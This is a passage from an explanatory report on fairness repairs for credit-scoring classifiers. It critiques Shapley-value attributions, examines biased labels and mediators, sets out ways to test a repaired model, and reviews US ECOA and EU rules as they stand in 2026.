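|---|---|
| PC | From sex directly, and through marital status, household role, type of employer and working hours |
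| Greedy Equivalence Search | From sex directly, none from race |
| Fast Causal Inference | From marital status, with those from sex, race and age unresolved |

An attribution based on the second diagram would give race no mediated effect on income, and one based on the third would need further assumptions before it could be computed. Zanna and colleagues warn against reading a missing path as proof that race has no effect. Ferrara notes that methods like these often assume that the data include every relevant cause. This assumption is hardly plausible for Adult, which has no information on inherited wealth or on discrimination by employers.

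### Irrelevant features with non-zero values

Another group of critics argues that Shapley values can mislead even about the classifier itself. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no features, in which all four combinations are equally common:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
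| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

A person with x₁ = x₂ = 1 gets an output of 1, and x₁ = 1 guarantees this output whatever the value of x₂. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, so only x₁ is relevant here.

The average output is 0.75. It is 1 among people with x₁ = 1, and 1.25 among people with x₂ = 1. The Shapley values are therefore

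x₁: ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

x₂: ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The irrelevant feature gets all of the attribution, leaving none for the relevant one. The two features are independent, so marginal and conditional substitution give the same result. Similarly, the second woman in the loan example had a non-zero Shapley value for sex, even though her sex had no effect on her score.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already shown that such cases exist. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), which sides with the critics, reports that defenders reply that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. In the example, the Shapley values divide the difference between this person's output and the average, and people with x₂ = 1 have higher outputs on average. The critics answer that Shapley values are popular because of bolder claims, such as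 that a feature with no influence on a prediction gets a value of zero. The dummy-player axiom does not guarantee a value of zero for x₂, because x₂ changes the output for people with x₁ = 0.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) offers a more qualified defence. It proves that SHAP values are informative about a model if they stay nearly constant in a region around the person whose prediction is being explained. This can happen only where the model's output is stable, and a developer usually has no guarantee of that.

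Létoffé and colleagues propose a different value function, which is 1 if a set of features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, it gives x₁ a value of 1 and x₂ a value of 0. In practice, its rankings differ greatly from SHAP's. For a logistic regression on Adult, the average overlap between the two rankings was below 0.4, where 1 means identical. But the new values do not depend on how far the output moves, so they could not be used to divide a discriminative risk of 0.30 among the features that produce it.

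The critics' argument is stronger when the goal is to repair a classifier, because an edit creates only one of the hybrid inputs that a Shapley value averages over. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. One can test whether x₂ matters for this person by changing x₂ and checking whether the prediction changes.

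### Biased labels

None of these attributions can detect a classifier that reproduces wrong labels. To measure how much harm such labels do, Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fraction of the high-income women in Adult's training data as low-income. They then trained a logistic regression without sex as an input and tested it on people whose labels they had not changed.

| High-earning women relabelled | Equal opportunity gap |
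|---|---|
| None | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.52 |
| All | 0.55 |

Mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women was as harmful as removing all women from the training data, which raised the gap to 0.21. Removing 80% of the women left the gap at 0.09.

Proxies explain much of the damage from wrong labels. In Adult, the other features reveal a person's sex, so the classifier could learn to give women worse predictions. In COMPAS, the other features reveal race much less well (an AUC of 0.69), and even relabelling every favourable case in the disadvantaged group produced no significant change in the gap. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies from Adult one at a time, the effect of the wrong labels shrank.

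*FairSHAP* would have flagged nothing in these classifiers, because they didn't use sex. Even if a classifier does use sex, the method's edits leave the wrong labels in place. If the data wrongly record a woman as having defaulted, the label rule pairs her with a man who defaulted. Any values *FairSHAP* copies into her record come from him, and the new classifier still learns that someone with her edited record is a bad risk.

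Biased labels can also prevent the usual tests from detecting the harm. Suppose 50 of 100 women would repay, but the data record ten of these as defaulters. A classifier that approves exactly the other 40 has a measured true positive rate of 100%, but the real rate is 80%. Ceccon and colleagues avoided this problem only because they had added the errors themselves and could test on the original labels.

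A lender has no such clean copy. Ceccon and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning sign when a classifier separates favourable from unfavourable cases less well in the disadvantaged group, but this could equally mean that the features are less informative about that group. Checking a sample of labels against original payment records would give better evidence. Even this can't show how rejected applicants would have behaved, because they never had a loan to repay.

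### When a mediator is a legitimate ground

Even if the labels are sound and the causal diagram is right, somebody still has to decide which causal paths are acceptable. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) notes that this approach, known as path-specific fairness, lets institutions choose the admissible paths. In the university example, Frye and colleagues treated the choice of department as a legitimate reason for different admission rates. If the university had given some departments fewer places because women prefer them, the result would still have counted as fair under the same calculation.

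Accepting a mediator is easiest to justify when it measures something the decision should depend on. Heavy debts make a loan harder for anyone to repay, and a lender that ignored them would approve people who then default and lose their homes. The lender may also have had no part in causing the difference in debts between groups. Rajamanickam argues that when most of a gap is mediated, the remedy lies largely outside the classifier, in underwriting rules or in investment in poorer communities.

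However, a mediator can carry earlier discrimination into a new decision, as in the earlier example of salaries and interest rates. Zanna and colleagues note that employment history may look like evidence of qualification when it partly reflects discriminatory hiring or unequal responsibility for care. A mediator can also be predictive without being an accurate measure. Begley and colleagues found that marital status contributed more to accuracy on the Adult dataset than any other feature, and also contributed heavily to the parity gap. They suggest weighing the two contributions against each other, but some of that accuracy may come from marital status standing in for sex.

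Some of this disagreement is about facts. A lender can check whether an employment gap predicts default equally well for men and women, and whether it still helps once the model includes a more direct measure, such as current income. If it adds nothing, there is little reason to keep it. If it still predicts default, and does so equally well for both sexes, the remaining question is who should bear the burden of past disadvantage, which no one can answer from attributions.

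The choice of which features count as legitimate grounds can matter more than any technical detail. Rajamanickam estimates that lenders in New York would be responsible for 1.9 points of the gap in denials if all four financial features are legitimate grounds, and for 7.9 points if none are. Zanna and colleagues recommend recording this kind of choice, along with the causal assumptions, in a document that accompanies the fairness assessment. A lender would do well to write that document before seeing the estimates, when it doesn't yet know which choice favours it.

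## Testing the repaired classifier and its legal standing

The document that records which features count as legitimate grounds should also name the fairness measure, the cut-off and the smallest improvement worth having. A developer who chooses these after testing can nearly always find some measure that improved. In Bian's experiments, for example, both approval gaps fell in all six cases, but the gap in how often approvals were correct widened in four.

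Some conflict between measures is unavoidable. Suppose 70% of men and 50% of women would repay, and a classifier approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, whatever their sex. It then approves 69% of the men and 55% of the women, and 91% of the approved men repay, compared with 82% of the approved women. Within each group,

approval rate × precision = true positive rate × repayment rate

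so if the repayment rates differ, the other three rates cannot all be equal (unless the true positive rate is zero). Fixing the measure in advance exposes a repair that missed its target and improved something else by chance.

### Untouched test data

The developer should set the test records aside before any matching, so that none of them is edited or used as a reference. Testing on these records shows whether the repair works only on edited records, as in the retraining example. Tuning the threshold T requires a third set of records. Ceccon and colleagues split their tabular data 80-10-10 into training, validation and test sets, and repeated each training run ten times with different seeds.

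Test sets are easy to contaminate by accident. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, used the records of 24,468 heart patients on blood thinners, of whom 2.3%, or about 560, had a major bleed within a year. But the accuracy, precision and recall they report imply that about half of their 15,959 test records were bleeds, so the test set must contain many repeated or artificial records. If they added these before splitting the data, near-copies of the same patient could be in both the training and the test set. That would explain why their random forest was 99% accurate, while their logistic regression was only 68% accurate.

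### Risk, gaps and error rates together

Discriminative risk and the group gaps should appear in the same table, because either can improve without the other, as the results for CorrelationRemover and Disparate Impact Remover showed. The gaps should keep their signs to show whether a repair has merely reversed the disadvantage.

The table also needs approval rates and error rates, because a classifier can become fairer while becoming useless. Anderson and Visweswaran trained a neural network to predict urinary tract infections in small children with a fever, then retrained it with a constraint on the difference in error rates between Black children and others. The difference shrank, but recall, the share of infections that the network detected, fell from 53% to 1.4%. The published figures imply that the retrained network flagged about five of the 387 children in the test set and found two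 of roughly 138 infections. Its accuracy was still 64%, the same as predicting no infection for every child.

### Two controls

The first comparison should be with a classifier trained on the original data without the protected attribute. Such a classifier has no discriminative risk, so falsifying training records is useful only if it brings smaller gaps between groups or better accuracy.

The second control, like Bian's ablation, replaces an equal number of randomly chosen values with those of the matched references, to test whether the Shapley values contributed anything beyond matching and luck. The random edits should actually change as many values in each feature and each group as *FairSHAP* did. The control needs more than one random draw. With 19 draws, the repair would beat them all only one time in twenty if the Shapley values made no difference.

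### Groups, subgroups and sample sizes

A repair can help most women but harm some, such as older women in part-time work, and an average over all women can hide that harm. The developer should therefore also report errors for subgroups, with confidence intervals because subgroups quickly become small. The table shows what happens to an observed gap of 0.10 when the lender approves 90% of men and 80% of women. The last column gives the gap that a test would detect about 80% of the time.

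| People in each group | 95% interval for the gap | Smallest gap usually detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.12 to 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.00 to 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.04 |

Ferrara criticises fixed limits such as the four-fifths rule, which requires the lower approval rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. A lender that approved 14 of 20 women and 18 of 20 men would fail the rule, even though the confidence interval for the gap includes zero. A lender that approved 80% of 1,000 women and 90% of 1,000 men would pass, even though the gap is certainly real. Ferrara instead uses a Wald test for large groups, which compares the gap with its standard error, and Bayesian inference for small ones. Below a certain group size, the data can't show whether the classifier is unfair, and the developer should say so rather than report that no unfairness was found.

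### Attributions after retraining

The old Shapley values describe the classifier as it was before the repair. Computing them again can reveal that the classifier now relies on a proxy in place of the feature the developer neutralised, as happened with marital status and household role on the Adult dataset. It also shows whether the reasons the lender gives its staff and applicants are out of date.

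Anderson and Visweswaran measured how much a fairness constraint changes such explanations. They trained four kinds of model on the infection, COMPAS and heart-patient data, with and without a constraint on equalised odds between Black people and everyone else. They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value and compared the rankings with and without the constraint using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

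| Model | Infections (7 features) | COMPAS (9 features) | Heart patients (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

With seven features, a ρ of 0.61 would result if the top feature dropped to fifth place, the four below it each moved up one, and the last two swapped. A change that large would matter to a doctor who had learnt which features the model relies on. However, this network had stopped detecting infections, so its new ranking explains very little. The ranking could also change by different amounts for different groups. For the random forest on COMPAS, ρ was 0.72 among Black defendants and 0.87 among the others.

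Anderson and Visweswaran's significance tests are misleading. They tested whether the two rankings were unrelated and, when they could not rule this out, concluded that the rankings differed significantly. With only seven features, that test has little power, so they count the random forest's ρ of 0.93 on the infection data as a significant change but a ρ of 0.76 for some of the heart patients as stable. Retraining the original classifier with a new random seed can change a ranking by itself, and the size of that change would be a better benchmark. Their method also constrained the training and left the data unchanged, so the figures do not predict how far *FairSHAP* would change a ranking.

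### The equal-treatment test

The developer can also run the test described earlier, from work by Mougan Navarro, Ferrara and others, on the new attributions. In this test, a second classifier, the inspector, is trained to predict people's group from their Shapley values. The developer should use people who were not in the original classifier's training data, train the inspector on half of them and measure its AUC on the other half. With 100 people from each group in the second half, an inspector that had learnt nothing would score between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests. The inspector's AUC of 0.74 on census data would be well outside that range.

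The test detects biases that offset each other. It also detects the additive penalty for women that *FairSHAP* missed, because that penalty makes the Shapley value for sex negative for every woman and positive for every man, which gives an AUC of 1.

Ferrara goes too far in writing that an above-chance result proves that the model treats the groups differently, at least if that means disparate treatment. Under the sex-blind loan formula, a man and a woman with the same record always get the same score. But 40% of the women and 10% of the men in the pool of 200 have an employment gap and part-time work, and their Shapley values show it. If the inspector guesses that these people are women, its AUC is

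0.4 × 0.9 + ½ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.65

The original formula gives an AUC of 1 and the repaired one gives 0.65, so the test detects the improvement. The remaining 0.15 above chance comes entirely from employment history, which may be a legitimate ground for the decision.

A developer can also train a classifier so that its attributions look innocent, so an outside audit should test outcomes as well.

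### American credit rules

American rules are strictest about the direct use of protected attributes. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements ECOA, lets a statistically sound credit-scoring system use age under certain conditions, but no other prohibited basis "may be used as a variable". The CFPB kept that sentence in its final rule of 22 April 2026. The retrained classifier in *FairSHAP* takes sex or race as an input, so the method in its published form is unsuitable for American lenders.

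The rule on proxies depends on intent. A neutral criterion is unlawful if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. A feature that merely correlates with sex doesn't meet that description. In practice, lenders are more cautious. Research that Sharma cites found that institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, and that practitioners complain that regulators have given them no concrete guidance on what counts as a proxy.

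In the biggest change, the CFPB deleted the "effects test" from the commentary, effective 21 July 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Under that test, ECOA might prohibit a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less disparate way. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

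A lender would still be unwise to stop measuring group gaps, for several reasons:

- The courts may disagree with the CFPB. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does, though one of those judgments was later vacated on other grounds, and two more have assumed so without deciding.
- The rule itself is under challenge. The lawsuit that Rouzer announced on 29 October 2026, in the federal court in Massachusetts, is the second against it, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.
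- Other laws still apply. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims, and some state laws do too.

Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' demographics to check their own compliance. It declined to add this to the regulation, saying the guidance would have to be too detailed.

### Could editing by group be disparate treatment?

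The CFPB's rule does not mention editing training records, so any answer about whether the practice is legal is an inference. Bian's experiments do not cover the case where a lender uses sex to choose the edits but trains the final classifier without it, because their classifiers kept that column.

The lender's best defence is that an applicant's sex doesn't affect their score, so a man and a woman with the same record get the same result. The edits are to past customers' records. *FairSHAP* also applies one rule to both groups and chooses edits by how much the old classifier's treatment depended on sex, without aiming at any particular approval rate. Other methods also use group membership only in training, including Sharma's feature adjuster and some established ways of searching for less discriminatory models. Their use shows that the industry considers the practice defensible, but a court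 may not accept it.

The counterargument is that sex still determined which records the lender changed, and those changes affect people. In the retraining example, 10 of the 40 women with an employment gap and part-time work had repaid, compared with 70% of all other applicants. Without sex as an input, a classifier trained on the original records predicts a repayment probability of 0.25 for the 40 women and 0.70 for everyone else. After the edits, it predicts 0.61 for everyone. At a cut-off of 0.6, the edits get the 40 women approved, although most such women default. At 0.65, the edits cause all 100 men to be refused loans, because the lender removed a useful predictor from women's records.

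A man in that position could point out that the commentary forbids both advantaging and disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. He could also cite the CFPB's explanation of the rule, in which the agency objects to "balancing" that treats similar people differently by race, national origin or sex to even out results. The old exception for programmes that help disadvantaged groups would not protect the lender, because the new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for such programmes.

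The risk therefore seems real but depends on how the lender makes the edits. It is greatest if the lender adjusts T until approval rates match, since that is hard to tell from balancing. Dropping the attribute, or removing a doubtful feature from every record, is much easier to defend. A lender should get legal advice before editing, particularly since it may hold some demographic data only to test itself, and Regulation B forbids using such data to evaluate creditworthiness.

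### European law

EU directives from 2000 and 2004 prohibit race and sex discrimination in access to goods and services, including credit. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of the protected characteristic, and it doesn't require intent. Any discriminative risk that remains after a repair is therefore a problem if it lowers an applicant's score. Using a criterion inseparable from the characteristic, as pregnancy is from sex, is also direct discrimination. Other proxies usually fall under indirect discrimination, where a neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Such a criterion is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, so European lenders have to justify unequal outcomes that the CFPB no longer asks American lenders to justify under ECOA.

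The EU's AI Act adds duties concerning training data. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and their providers will have to examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. These duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The amendments have applied since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Ceccon and colleagues criticise the act for leaving open how a provider should detect and correct bias, so it neither requires nor rules out a method like *FairSHAP*.

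The amendments also make it easier to obtain the data that such methods need. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a new Article 4a, which allows providers to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict reuse, and keep the data secure. Providers need this permission for data on race, which European data protection law treats as sensitive, but not for data on sex, which it treats as ordinary personal data. The article only permits them to process data, so edits that depend on a person's group must still comply with the equality directives.

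Article 4a also requires the provider to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. A lender that edits records by race should finish the subgroup tests and the equal-treatment test before it declares the correction complete, because it may not be able to repeat them on the same people afterwards.
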